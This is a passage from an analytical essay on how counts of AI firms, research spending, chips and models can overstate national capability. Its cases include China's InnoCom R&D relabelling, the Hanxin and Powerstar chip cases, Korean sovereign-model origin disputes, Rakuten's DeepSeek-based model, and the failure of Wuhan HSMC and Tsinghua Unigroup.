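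After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, filings by companies deploying existing models surged within about three months, and filings of newly developed models surged within about six. Qian links the surges to companies rushing to offer DeepSeek's model or compete with it. Allowing for review time, one laboratory's breakthrough seems to have raised the national count, so a forecaster who waited for the count to rise would have learned of the breakthrough months late.

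### Firms that falsely claim to do AI

Zeng took the claim that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake from the consultancy Deloitte. Deloitte's *中国人工智能产业白皮书* (2018), a white paper on China's AI industry, says only that the share *may* be that high. It cites an article by or about the investor Wei Zhe for the 90% and gives no source for the 99%.

Zeng's article leaves out the "may". It also cites Wei separately for the view that 90% of AI products on the Chinese market were fake, so a reader could mistake one man's opinion for two findings. By early 2022, The Economist's *Can China create a world-beating AI industry?* was reporting a Deloitte estimate that 99% of self-described AI start-ups were fake. That figure originated in an investor's remark, and the article gave only the highest number.

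Zeng also quotes Li Yizeng of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, who thought 90% of AI products, such as smart speakers and robots, did not contain "real" AI. Li's estimate is about products, not companies, and a company with one poor product may do serious work elsewhere.

False claims may still have been common, and Deloitte, Zeng and The Economist all treat them as a real problem. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI, told The Economist that fake firms waste public money and occupy skilled people who could do better work elsewhere. If he is right, fake firms can reduce a country's capability while raising its firm count.

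Deloitte's white paper reports that local governments had opened more than 60 AI parks by 2018, and that some stood largely empty because officials had followed a trend without having enough companies to fill them. The inland province of Guizhou had six parks, as many as Shanghai, yet the paper's chart of AI firms in 2017 shows 131 in Shanghai and one in Guizhou. The chart is surely incomplete, and Deloitte attributes Guizhou's parks to its large data-centre industry. Even so, a forecaster who counted parks would have ranked the two places equal.

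In 2019 the London investment company MMC Ventures checked 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European Union countries one by one and judged 1,580 of them genuine, according to Computing's *Forty per cent of AI start-ups in Europe aren't involved in AI*. The rest, about 44%, made no important use of AI in their business. MMC Ventures' *The State of AI 2019* (2019) therefore puts the number of European AI start-ups at about 1,600.

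Outside websites that list start-ups had often applied the AI label, as The Quint points out, so many of the other firms had not lied. But the firms had little reason to correct the label, because companies with it could attract 15% to 50% more funding than other technology firms, according to HEC Paris's summary of the study. Investors' enthusiasm can therefore inflate a count much as a subsidy does. MMC was a keen investor in AI, so it had a commercial reason to tell real AI companies from the rest, but also some reason to present the field as thriving.

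MMC's test would separate firms less well today, because almost any software company can add a chatbot that runs on someone else's model. A forecaster interested in the frontier would need a stricter test, such as whether the firm trains its own large models.

A forecaster with access to the list behind an official count could apply such a test to a sample. Suppose that 100 of the ministry's 6,600 enterprises are drawn at random and 10 of them pass. The share of the whole list that would pass is then probably between about 5% and 18%, or very roughly 300 to 1,200 firms. This range is wide, but far narrower than the gap between 6,600 and 1.4 million.

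## How spending, chips and models are relabelled

A company with real engineers and products can still inflate a national total by relabelling existing spending, products or models as new work in the favoured field. It may record office costs as research spending, or give a foreign chip or model a local name. This is harder to spot than an empty shell company because the expense, chip or model is real.

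### Research spending at a tax threshold

Economists have measured relabelling most carefully in China's InnoCom programme, which cuts corporate income tax for companies the government certifies as high-tech. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011.

A certified firm paid 15% tax on its profits instead of the standard 25%, or 33% before a reform in 2008. To qualify after the reform, it had to spend a minimum share of its sales revenue on research and development:

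- 6% if its annual sales were below 50 million yuan
- 4% if they were between 50 million and 200 million yuan
- 3% if they were above 200 million yuan

To qualify for the lower tax rate, a firm also needed enough graduates, research staff and sales of "high-tech" products, but officials found these conditions harder to check. The lower rate applied to the firm's whole profit. A large firm got the full tax cut if it reported research spending of 3.0% of sales, but no tax cut if it reported 2.9%.

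Chen and colleagues plotted how many firms reported each level of research spending. Without the tax cut, the number of firms should fall smoothly as the level rises. Instead, small firms bunched at 6%, medium-sized firms at 4% and large firms at 3%, and no group bunched at another group's threshold. Before 2008, when a single threshold of 5% applied to everyone, firms bunched only at 5%. Large foreign-owned firms already had low tax rates in those years and showed no clear bunching, but they began to bunch at 3% after the reform ended their special rates. The tax cut seems to be the only plausible cause of all these patterns. The researchers estimated that in 2011 the programme raised reported research spending by about 25% among large firms in the affected range, 17% among medium-sized firms and 10% among small ones.

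The researchers then looked for the source of the extra spending. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, business travel and equipment. Firms can't easily invent expenses, because the tax authority keeps records of invoices between firms and their business partners. They can much more easily relabel a real travel bill as research, and an auditor may not notice. If firms were doing this, their other administrative expenses should drop just where reported research reaches the threshold. The tax records show a drop there of 0.8% of sales among large firms, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The drop was 1.4% among small firms and 1.3% among medium-sized ones. Firms could also have reached the threshold by under-reporting their sales, but the researchers found no sign of that.

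Part of the drop may come from firms correcting honest mistakes. A firm that had never kept careful research accounts might check them once a tax cut depended on them, and find that it had been recording its engineers' costs in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the assumption that a quarter of the drop reflected real changes in spending, and most of their estimates changed little.

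To separate real research from relabelled spending, they built a model in which each firm decides whether to aim for the threshold and how much to relabel. The relabelled share is

relabelled share = (reported research − real research) / reported research

Fitted to large firms, which did more than 80% of the research, the model gave an estimated average relabelled share of 24.2%. The share ranged from 4.3% for firms at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth. The firms that relabelled most had the fewest good research projects to spend money on.

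A hypothetical firm has sales of 1 billion yuan and a taxable profit of 100 million. It spends 19.5 million on research, or 1.95% of sales, and needs to report 30 million. In this example, it relabels the average share and increases its real research by 16.4%, the median increase in the model.

| Million yuan | Before | After, in reality | After, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 19.5 | 22.7 | 30.0 |
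| Other administrative expenses | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.7 |
| Total | 79.5 | 82.7 | 82.7 |

The firm spends an extra 3.2 million yuan and saves about 10 million a year in tax. Its reported research grows by 54% and its real research by 16%. Relabelling accounts for 24% of the firm's reported research but about 70% of the reported growth (7.3 of the 10.5 million). The share of growth matters because forecasters often watch growth. The difference between the two shares also explains why an earlier version of the work, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) summarised under the same title, gave a relabelled share of 45%. That figure was a share of the increase and came from an earlier method of estimation.

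The other three-quarters of reported research was real and useful. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a firm's real research raises its productivity by 9%, well within the range of 2% to 17% found in earlier research, mostly on rich countries. By that estimate, productivity in the example rises by a little over 1%. Chen and colleagues argue that relabelling explains why other economists had concluded that Chinese firms got unusually little from their research. Dividing a normal gain by inflated spending makes each yuan look less productive than it was. A forecaster should therefore discount the quantity of Chinese research in such statistics, but this study gives no reason to discount its quality.

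The 24.2% estimate doesn't apply to all Chinese research spending, because firms far above a threshold gain nothing by relabelling, and neither do firms too far below to reach it. The estimate also comes from manufacturers before the AI boom. More generally, firms relabel more when the reward is larger. In simulations with a 6% threshold, lowering the tax rate for certified firms from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points.

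A threshold can still be better than the usual alternative, a tax credit for every yuan of research. With a credit, auditors must check many more firms, so each firm is less likely to be caught relabelling. Whether the programme was worth its cost depends on how much one firm's research helps others. Chen and colleagues calculate that it breaks even for society if doubling average research spending makes other firms 6.9% more productive, and they note that many studies find larger effects.

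Forecasters could use the same method to catch relabelling in AI budgets. When AI spending rises suddenly, they should check whether spending under a related heading fell in the same year. Suppose a bank starts reporting its existing data analysts as an AI team because a grant depends on it. Its reported AI spending will rise, and its reported spending on data analysis will fall by about the same amount.

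### Foreign chips with Chinese names

With chips, people can relabel the product itself. In 2003 Chen Jin, a professor at Shanghai Jiaotong University, presented a chip called Hanxin as a Chinese design. It was a digital signal processor, which handles signals such as sound and images. He became a national hero almost overnight, according to China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006). Central ministries, the Shanghai government and the university put public money into the project, and by 2006 there were supposedly four generations of Hanxin chips.

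The Christian Science Monitor's *Research fraud rampant in China* reports that on 17 January 2006 one of his assistants, apparently afraid of being implicated, posted an exposé on an online bulletin board run by Xinhua. The Ministry of Science and Technology began an investigation that month, covering all four generations of the chip, according to The Register's *Chinese academic fired for 'faking' chip designs* (2006). In May the university announced that the chips were fake and identified Hanxin as a DSP 56800E, made by the American company Motorola. The object shown at the 2003 launch, which senior officials attended, was a painted piece of metal, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

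China Daily's *Dean sacked for chip research fraud* (2006) reports that investigators found Chen Jin had deceived the technical appraisal teams sent by the work's funders. He lost his professorship, his deanship and a national scholarly title, and two central government bodies stopped funding his projects.

Experts had examined the work, but it took an insider to expose the fraud. An appraisal team that tests a chip supplied by its developer can learn whether the chip runs, but may learn little about who designed it without the design files and the factory's records. For more than two years, anyone counting Chinese-designed signal processors could have included several that did not exist. Nobody can tell how common such frauds were from the ones that became public. Campaigners against research fraud told The Christian Science Monitor that public disgrace was the exception.

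Powerleader, a computer maker in Shenzhen, released its Powerstar P3-01105 processor on 6 May 2023. Three weeks later the technology site Tom's Hardware used a result from Geekbench, a program that tests processors, to report that the chip was identical to the Core i3-10105, an older processor from the American company Intel. Powerleader replied that the chip was "a customised product developed with the support of Intel", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese computer maker Powerleader says its CPU was developed*. It also said it had not applied for national or local subsidies for the chip. Intel made no public comment at the time.

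Caixin's *Chinese Computer Maker Says Its Chip was Made With 'Support' From Intel* (2023) reports that Powerleader's chairman, Li Ruijie, had already said at the launch that the chip was based on Intel's x86 architecture and came out of a collaboration with Intel. A buyer could still have taken him to mean that Powerleader had designed a new chip that runs the same software as Intel's. An architecture such as x86 is the set of instructions that a processor understands, and two companies can design very different processors for the same one.

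These cases are very different. Investigators established that Chen Jin had lied to obtain public money. Powerleader admitted Intel's involvement from the start and denied seeking any subsidy, and a benchmark result alone doesn't prove what is inside a chip. But even if everything Powerleader said is true, the Powerstar is no evidence that China can design such a processor, because the company itself said the chip relied on Intel's help.

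### How a national model can rest on foreign weights

Relabelling a model takes even less equipment. Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Training weights from scratch is the expensive part of making a large model, so a developer who starts with someone else's can skip most of the cost, train the model a little further on local-language text, and release the result under a new name.

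Building new models on foreign ones is common and usually lawful. Between January and August 2026, South Korean developers published 1,845 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, according to *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026). Chinese models were the basis for 49.3% of them, American models for 35.9% and Korean models for 14.9%. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 46.8% by itself. The report behind these figures attributes the appeal of Chinese models to their low cost and adaptability. A forecaster who used the total to measure South Korea's ability to train models would be counting about 1,570 that were built on foreign models. The other 275 or so are probably based on a much smaller number of original Korean models.

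Some developers state plainly that they built their model from an existing one instead of training it from scratch. According to the description of RakutenAI-7B on NVIDIA's website, Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, started from the trained weights of Mistral-7B, a French model. Rakuten also enlarged the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes, from 32,000 pieces to 48,000 so that it could handle Japanese more efficiently.

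### How outsiders test a model's origin

When a developer says less, outsiders can compare its model with the suspected original if both sets of weights are public. The architecture, meaning the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect, is the easiest thing to compare. A match is only weak evidence of copied weights, because another team can follow a published design and train its own weights from random starting values.

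Tokenizers give a little more information. Vocabularies built separately will share many common words and word fragments but differ on the rest. A very large overlap suggests that one team took the other's tokenizer. This wouldn't prove that it took the weights, because a team can borrow a tokenizer and train its own weights.

The best evidence available from outside is usually in the parameters. Analysts often treat the parameters of one part of a model as a long list of numbers and calculate its cosine similarity to the matching list from another model. For two lists a and b,

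cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) / (length of a × length of b)

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated in direction.

Two lists that each contain a million random numbers centred on zero will typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.001 of zero, so a value of 0.99 across millions of such parameters would be practically impossible by chance. But most large models also contain normalisation layers (often called LayerNorm), which keep values within a stable range during training. Their parameters usually start at 1 and often stay positive instead of centring on zero, so they have a high cosine similarity even in unrelated models.

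The lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.2) show how misleading this can be. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing them, is −0.65. The lists have little in common except that all their numbers are close to 1.

Even a good comparison of two models' parameters can miss copying. A developer can reorder the units inside a layer without changing what the model does, and a position-by-position comparison may then find no match. Parameter comparisons also miss distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs without using its weights.

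Training records can give stronger evidence of whether a model was trained from scratch. A developer that did so should have logs of the whole training run, as well as checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. The early checkpoints should be close to random and perform badly. These records come from the developer, so an inspector has to trust them to some extent, but a consistent set of checkpoints from a large training run would be hard to fake.

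### Two disputes in South Korea

In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to build a "sovereign" AI model and offered them computing power and other support. Each team had to design and train its model from scratch, so fine-tuned foreign models did not qualify. The government wanted to protect the country in case American or Chinese companies raised their prices or withdrew their licences, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*.

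On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, who runs a Korean AI start-up, alleged that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His main evidence was that some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters were 96.8% similar.

Upstage held a public session the next day and streamed it on YouTube. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints, and argued that high similarity between LayerNorm parameters was normal in unrelated models. He also compared the tokenizers. Digital Today reports that Solar Open's had 196,000 entries and the other model's about 150,000, with about 80,000 in common. Kim gave the overlap as 41%, which is the share of Solar Open's larger vocabulary, and said that tokenizers of the same family usually share more than 70%. The overlap is 53% of the other model's vocabulary, which is also below 70%.

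The training records were much better evidence than Kim's argument about the number of disputed parameters. He said that these made up about 0.0004% of the model, and that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different. But the small size of the part that Ko examined doesn't show whether the rest was different.

Ko apologised on 3 January for publicising his claim before checking it further, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. If such a similarity is normal in unrelated models, as Kim argued, it is little evidence of copying (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

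The complaint against Naver Cloud, another of the five teams, held up. Outsiders found that the vision encoder in one of its models, the part that turns images into a form a language model can use, closely matched Qwen's. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Seungwon Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51%. Analysts also found a high Pearson correlation, which can't be explained by LayerNorm's tendency to produce high similarity scores. Naver confirmed it had used the Chinese encoder. It called this an engineering decision to use a proven component, said it had its own vision technology, and argued that an encoder should be judged separately from the generative part of the model.

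The science ministry disqualified Naver on 15 January. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that officials judged originality by technical, policy and ethical standards. Teams could use open-source tools but had to train the whole model from newly initialised weights, keep it free of outside licensing restrictions and comply with any open-source licence. Ten outside experts had reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs. Naver accepted the decision and said it would not try to re-enter.

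At a briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Naver had disclosed in its technical report that its video and audio encoders used the weights of an existing open model. He said that using outside encoders was common, and that the problem was that Naver had left the weights frozen instead of training them further. Upstage and another team, SK Telecom, had also drawn criticism over how they credited earlier work, but the experts treated this as an ethical shortcoming and let both teams through. Ryu promised more specific standards for later rounds, with scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself.

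A graded score would be more useful to a forecaster than a pass or fail. The case against Naver concerned its encoders, not its language model, so the disqualification is only weak evidence that Naver can't train a large language model. It is stronger evidence that Naver's complete system, which also handles images and sound, depended on foreign work.

A model can pass an origin test without being at the frontier. At the same briefing, Ryu said that LG AI Research, which came first in the evaluation, had matched or beaten its chosen target model, but that Korean models still trailed the world's best. In August 2026 the ministry kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage and dropped Motif Technologies, a start-up that had joined after the first round, despite Motif's strong results on global benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The government now plans a separate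 4.7 trillion won frontier AI programme from March 2027, while the original contest continues (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Forecasters should assess the two programmes separately, because success in the original contest would mainly show that Korean teams can build a model independently.

### A Japanese model and DeepSeek

On 17 March 2026 Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. GENIAC, a government programme, had paid part of the training cost. Rakuten (2026) said it had built the model by "leveraging the best from the open source community" and adding its own data, engineering and research. Its announcement doesn't name any earlier model as the starting point.

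In the model card, a description published with the weights, Rakuten lists 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each piece of text. DeepSeek had published the same two figures for its V3 model in December 2024. Kocpc, a small technology site openly hostile to Rakuten, reports that the name of DeepSeek's V3 appeared in a configuration file and that the layer sizes matched. It alleges that Rakuten first left out DeepSeek's licence text and then, after criticism, added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright.

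The matching sizes make it very likely that Rakuten used DeepSeek's design. They don't prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights, since it could have trained its own in the same design. But few companies could afford to train a model of that size from scratch, and a copyright notice would be easier to explain if Rakuten had used DeepSeek's files. Both companies have released their weights, so anyone with enough storage could compare them directly. Until someone reliable publishes a comparison, a forecaster should treat Rakuten AI 3.0 as probably derived from DeepSeek's model and give Japan little credit for training it.

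The MIT licence, which Kocpc says Rakuten removed, lets anyone modify and sell DeepSeek's model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Omitting the notice would breach the licence, but adding it later would not make the model evidence that Japan can train one from scratch. A forecaster who counts models by the company's nationality has the same problem with RakutenAI-7B, which openly credits its French base. Adapting a 671-billion-parameter model takes skill and a lot of computing power, and Rakuten may deserve credit for that. But a country that depends on foreign weights can follow the frontier only as long as foreign developers keep releasing strong models.

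### False claims of using AI

Some companies claim to use AI that they don't have. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a settlement with Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser that had told clients and the public it used AI and machine learning to turn its clients' data into investment decisions. The SEC found that Delphia had made false and misleading statements about this use of AI between 2019 and 2023 and did not have the capabilities it claimed. Delphia agreed to pay a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

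This differs from using a foreign model without crediting it. Delphia did not provide the service its clients believed they were paying for, whereas an undisclosed foreign model may still do everything its users expect.

The penalty was small compared with what a false claim can bring in. At the funding premium MMC Ventures reported for European start-ups, a company that would otherwise raise $10 million could raise an extra $1.5 million to $5 million by calling itself an AI firm. The SEC's case also rested on what Delphia had told clients and investors. A company that describes itself as an AI firm only in a business register or survey can enter the national count without giving a securities regulator reason to investigate.

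## Where subsidy money goes between announcement and working output

A firm that relabels its travel bills as research has at least spent the money. Many subsidy totals include money that nobody has spent yet, and some that nobody ever will. An official or journalist can honestly quote a figure from any of five stages:

- announced: a government or company publishes a plan with a total
- raised: investors, banks or a treasury commit money
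- paid out: the money reaches the company that is supposed to do the work
- spent: the company buys equipment and hires staff
- turned into output: the company makes something that works and that customers buy

For the first four stages,

spending on equipment and staff = announced total × share raised × share of that paid out × share of that spent as intended

Suppose a city announces 100 billion yuan for a chip factory and raises 60% of it. Half of the money raised has reached the company, which has spent 70% of what it received on equipment and staff. The company has therefore spent 21 billion yuan on the factory, about a fifth of the announced amount. Of the other 79 billion, the city never raised 40 billion, 30 billion may still arrive, and 9 billion is unspent or has gone elsewhere.

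### Wuhan Hongxin

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) registered in Wuhan, central China, in November 2017. It planned to make 14-nanometre and 7-nanometre logic chips, which do the computing in phones and servers (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). Even in early 2021, China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), could make nothing more advanced than 14 nanometres, according to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021). HSMC put the cost of its first phase at 52 billion yuan and its second at 76 billion, for a headline total of 128 billion.

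Much of what outsiders know about the company comes from an investigation that the Chinese business site 36Kr published in January 2021 and that later disappeared. Gan's *Out of bargaining chips* retells it in English, and Boyd's *Billion Dollar Heist* translates most of it. A man who called himself Cao Shan promised 1.8 billion yuan for 90% of the shares. The government of Dongxihu, the Wuhan district where the factory was to be built, put up 200 million for the other 10%. Cao's money never came, but the district added another 8 billion yuan by March 2019, bringing the 10% shareholder's total contribution to about 8.2 billion.

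The accounts disagree on some of these sums. Boyd's translation says the district had paid 6.5 billion by January 2019 and then about 1.5 billion a month by March. The monthly rate is probably a mistake. Ten months at that rate would have brought the total to 21.5 billion by the end of 2019, far above the official record, whereas a single payment of 1.5 billion would have brought it to the 8 billion that Gan reports.

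Wuhan's planning commission recorded 15.3 billion yuan of investment in HSMC by the end of 2019. Caixin reports that a local government said the following summer that 112.3 billion of the planned 128 billion, about 88%, had not arrived. The remaining 15.7 billion is close to the commission's figure from months earlier. Peng's *Have HSMC’s hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?* begins by saying that 128 billion yuan had vanished, but later says it is unclear how much of that sum ever reached the company.

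| Stage | What happened at HSMC | Yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Two-phase plan | 128 billion |
| Recorded as invested | Planning commission's figure for the end of 2019 | 15.3 billion |
| Paid in by the district | Founding stake and later injections | about 8.2 billion |
| Paid in by the majority owner | Promised 1.8 billion | 0 |
| Borrowed against equipment | Loan secured on a lithography machine, January 2020 | 580 million |
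| Left in cash | July 2020 | about 10 million |
| Turned into output | Commercial chips | none |

36Kr's reporters calculated that HSMC should still have had 12.4 billion yuan in cash after paying its contractors. Their calculation assumes that the planning commission's whole 15.3 billion reached the company as cash, but only the district's 8.2 billion has a known source. If the commission also counted land, unpaid building work or equipment on order, much of the 12.4 billion never existed as cash and could not have been stolen.

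Some money seems to have left through companies tied to the managers. The brother of HSMC's general manager, Li Xueyan, ran a consultancy that hired engineers from other chipmakers to write up their former employers' technology, then sold the documents to HSMC. The engineers earned 150,000 to 300,000 yuan a month. Even paying a hundred engineers the top rate for two years would have cost only 720 million yuan, so this scheme alone can't explain a gap of billions.

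HSMC also took money from its own builder. Torch, a construction group that had never built a chip factory, paid a deposit of hundreds of millions of yuan to win the contract and borrowed 700 million yuan from a bank on HSMC's behalf. In January 2020, Torch's workers stormed the district government's offices to demand 50 million yuan in unpaid wages. The factory Torch built was poor. The designers had copied old drawings of another company's factory, the floor wasn't level, and workers had to raise the ceiling to fit the main machine.

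That machine came from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. HSMC held a ceremony to welcome the machine on 22 December 2019 and mortgaged it to a local bank for 580 million yuan on 20 January 2020. The mortgage record described it as brand new and unused. An executive told Caixin that most of the other equipment HSMC had ordered never arrived because of payment problems.

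The district took full control in November 2020 and looked for new investors. In February 2021, HSMC asked all its employees to resign. It closed that June without having made any chips for sale, according to Lim's *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (2024).

### Why the project looked convincing

Cao Shan's real name was Bao Enbao, and he had no formal education beyond primary school. His business cards described him as a vice-president of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading contract chipmaker, or of the New York office of the computer maker Acer. A few phone calls would have shown that TSMC had no vice-president of that name and that Acer had no New York office.

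Dongxihu had a motive not to check the project closely, because it wanted a chip industry of its own. A rival district across the city had backed Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which went on to make memory chips successfully. Bao had failed to find backers in Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu and Nanjing before he came to Wuhan. When a promoter can keep asking until one government agrees, a bad project tends to end up with the government that checks least carefully.

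Hubei province then listed HSMC as a key construction project in 2018 and 2019. The 128 billion yuan project made the province's investment figures look better, so the listing didn't prove that experts had examined the plan, though outsiders could easily think it did. HSMC couldn't get national funding, however, because it had not completed the land and environmental paperwork for its second phase.

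Chiang Shang-Yi, who had led research and development at TSMC, gave HSMC its most persuasive endorsement when he joined as chief executive in June 2019. The district had already put in its 8 billion yuan by March, so his reputation mattered more for persuading others. Engineers came to work under him, some for twice their previous salary, and the staff grew to more than 400. ASML sold HSMC the machine largely because ASML's staff knew and trusted him. Its inspectors reportedly called his engineers the best team they had seen in mainland China.

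An observer at the end of 2019 could therefore have listed several good signs: provincial support, billions in public money, a famous chief executive, a strong team and a scarce machine. These signs were far from independent, because news of the public money had helped to attract Chiang, and Chiang had attracted the team and obtained the machine. His presence was good evidence that HSMC had people who could run a chip factory, but not that it could pay for one. He later said he had not known about the company's financial problems, and nobody had told him about the mortgage.

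Wuhan's government exaggerated the machine as well. It said no other machine on the Chinese mainland could make 7-nanometre chips, but an industry source told Caixin that SMIC owned about ten like it. Peng reports that officials had described it as an extreme ultraviolet machine, ASML's most advanced type, although HSMC listed it among its assets as an older deep ultraviolet one. SMIC has since made the 7-nanometre chip in a 2023 Huawei phone without an extreme ultraviolet machine, disproving Peng's claim that the older type is good only for 14-nanometre chips. HSMC's machine could probably have made 7-nanometre chips, as officials promised, in a company with the money and skill to use it.

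Checking whether the majority shareholder had paid in its 1.8 billion yuan was a better test than any of these endorsements, because paying is much easier for a founder who has the money and believes in the project than for a fraudster.

No prosecution over HSMC appears to have become public, though local courts don't publicise every case. Lim's 2024 account mentions fraud at the company but no trial, and 36Kr reported in 2021 that Bao was still managing about a dozen other chip projects. A veteran investor told 36Kr that local governments which discover fraud tend to absorb the loss and stop talking about it. If so, a forecaster who counts convictions will miss many such failures. China's national planning agency warned in October 2020 that it would hold those who financed such projects responsible for major losses.

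### Tsinghua Unigroup and the Big Fund

Tsinghua Unigroup lost its backers far more money than HSMC did, but it also owned real chip companies. Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Unigroup in 1988 to commercialise research. Zhao Weiguo, an engineering graduate who had worked in property and infrastructure, bought a large stake through his own company in 2009 and became chairman a year later, according to Xiao's *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*.

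Under Zhao, Unigroup paid $1.78 billion in 2013 for Spreadtrum, a Chinese phone-chip designer listed in New York, and bought a rival designer the next year. In 2015 it spent about $2.3 billion on a controlling stake in Hewlett-Packard's networking and server business in China. American authorities blocked its attempts to buy the memory chipmaker Micron and the disk-drive maker Western Digital. Unigroup's assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019, according to Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025).

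Unigroup's balance sheet combined growth from buying other Chinese companies with growth from founding YMTC in 2016. YMTC added something new, but the acquisitions left the country with no more chip designers than before. A forecaster who read the total as a measure of China's chip capability could have overestimated how fast that capability was growing.

Most of the growth came from borrowing. Xiao cites reports that Unigroup received 150 billion yuan in 2017 from the state-owned China Development Bank and the central government's semiconductor fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (known as the Big Fund). The Big Fund had raised only 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase, to invest across the whole industry, so much of the 150 billion was presumably bank lending that Unigroup would have had to repay, or a credit limit that it never fully used. Unigroup defaulted on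 a bond in November 2020, when it owed more than 200 billion yuan. A government-backed consortium took it over in 2022.

That July the authorities detained Zhao. Investigators focused on purchasing and renovation contracts that had allegedly avoided public bidding, and he pleaded guilty in September 2023, according to Caixin's *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (2025). On 14 May 2025 a court in Jilin province sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve, which normally becomes a life sentence if the prisoner commits no further crimes in that time. The court also fined him 12 million yuan, according to The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence*.

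Cui (2025), in *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement*, gives the sums from the court's statement:

- 470 million yuan in state assets, which Zhao embezzled by letting an associate's company buy property cheaply that Unigroup should have bought
- 890 million yuan in losses to the state, because he gave profitable business to associates or overpaid their companies for construction and management
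- 46 million yuan in losses to a listed company, which leased out projects to the same associate's company too cheaply

Zhao returned what he had embezzled, and the court gave this as one reason for the reprieve.

The case was part of a wider crackdown on the Big Fund. In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into the fund's head and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments. Prosecutors charged the chief executive with bribery in March 2024. There were also cases at smaller companies. According to Le's *Chinese chip maker vows no mercy for former chairman*, a court sentenced the founder of Ningbo Semiconductor International, an SMIC affiliate, to four years in prison for misusing funds and bribery, and he planned to appeal.

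### Theft, bad investment and business failure

The three sums in Zhao's case add up to about 1.4 billion yuan, or 0.7% of what Unigroup owed when it defaulted. The embezzlement alone was about 0.2%. Unigroup's creditors lost less than they were owed, because it still owned valuable companies and they got some of their money back. But a loss of only a tenth of the debt would have been 20 billion yuan, more than 40 times what Zhao embezzled.

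Theft is taking money for private use. A bad investment puts money into a project that careful investors would have turned down, even if nobody steals any of it. HSMC involved both. Its founders deceived the district, which paid 8.2 billion yuan, about 17 times what Zhao embezzled, to a company whose majority owner had paid nothing.

Ordinary business failure is different because a competent company can fail at a reasonable project. Peng cites a research institute that groups HSMC with another failed plant, the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries' venture in Chengdu. GlobalFoundries already made chips for customers around the world, so the local government was dealing with a real chipmaker, not an impostor. Such failures also tend to leave more behind, since trained engineers can find other jobs in the industry and another company can use a sound building. By contrast, an expert who inspected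 HSMC's factory thought it would be scrap within two years.

The sums in court cases probably understate corruption, since prosecutors list only what they can prove. Xiao thinks Zhao's figures are a small fraction of the waste and corruption of those years. A bribe can also do damage far beyond its size. If a fund manager takes 1 million yuan to approve an investment of 1 billion yuan in a weak company, the industry loses a billion that a better company could have used. This is still capture, even though nearly all the money reaches the recipient listed in the paperwork.

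The known sums suggest that poor choices waste much more subsidy money than embezzlement does. Subtracting only the amounts that Chinese courts have found to be stolen would barely reduce the total for China's chip spending. But a forecaster would be badly wrong to conclude from the scandals that most of the money was stolen, since the Big Fund also backed SMIC and YMTC.

### Why national totals disagree

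*U.S. Needs Greater Semiconductor Manufacturing Incentives* (2020), a leaflet from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's lobby group, lists the first two phases of the Big Fund, at $50 billion, among China's incentives. ITIF (2024), a report on Chinese chips, describes "hundreds of billions of dollars" in government investment. Both figures could be defensible, because the leaflet counts the amount that one fund had raised, while the report covers every kind of support for the whole industry.

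The Big Fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. How the third phase compares with the first two combined depends on the currency. Lim says it raised almost as much, which is correct in dollars ($47.5 billion against $48.2 billion). In yuan, it raised slightly more.

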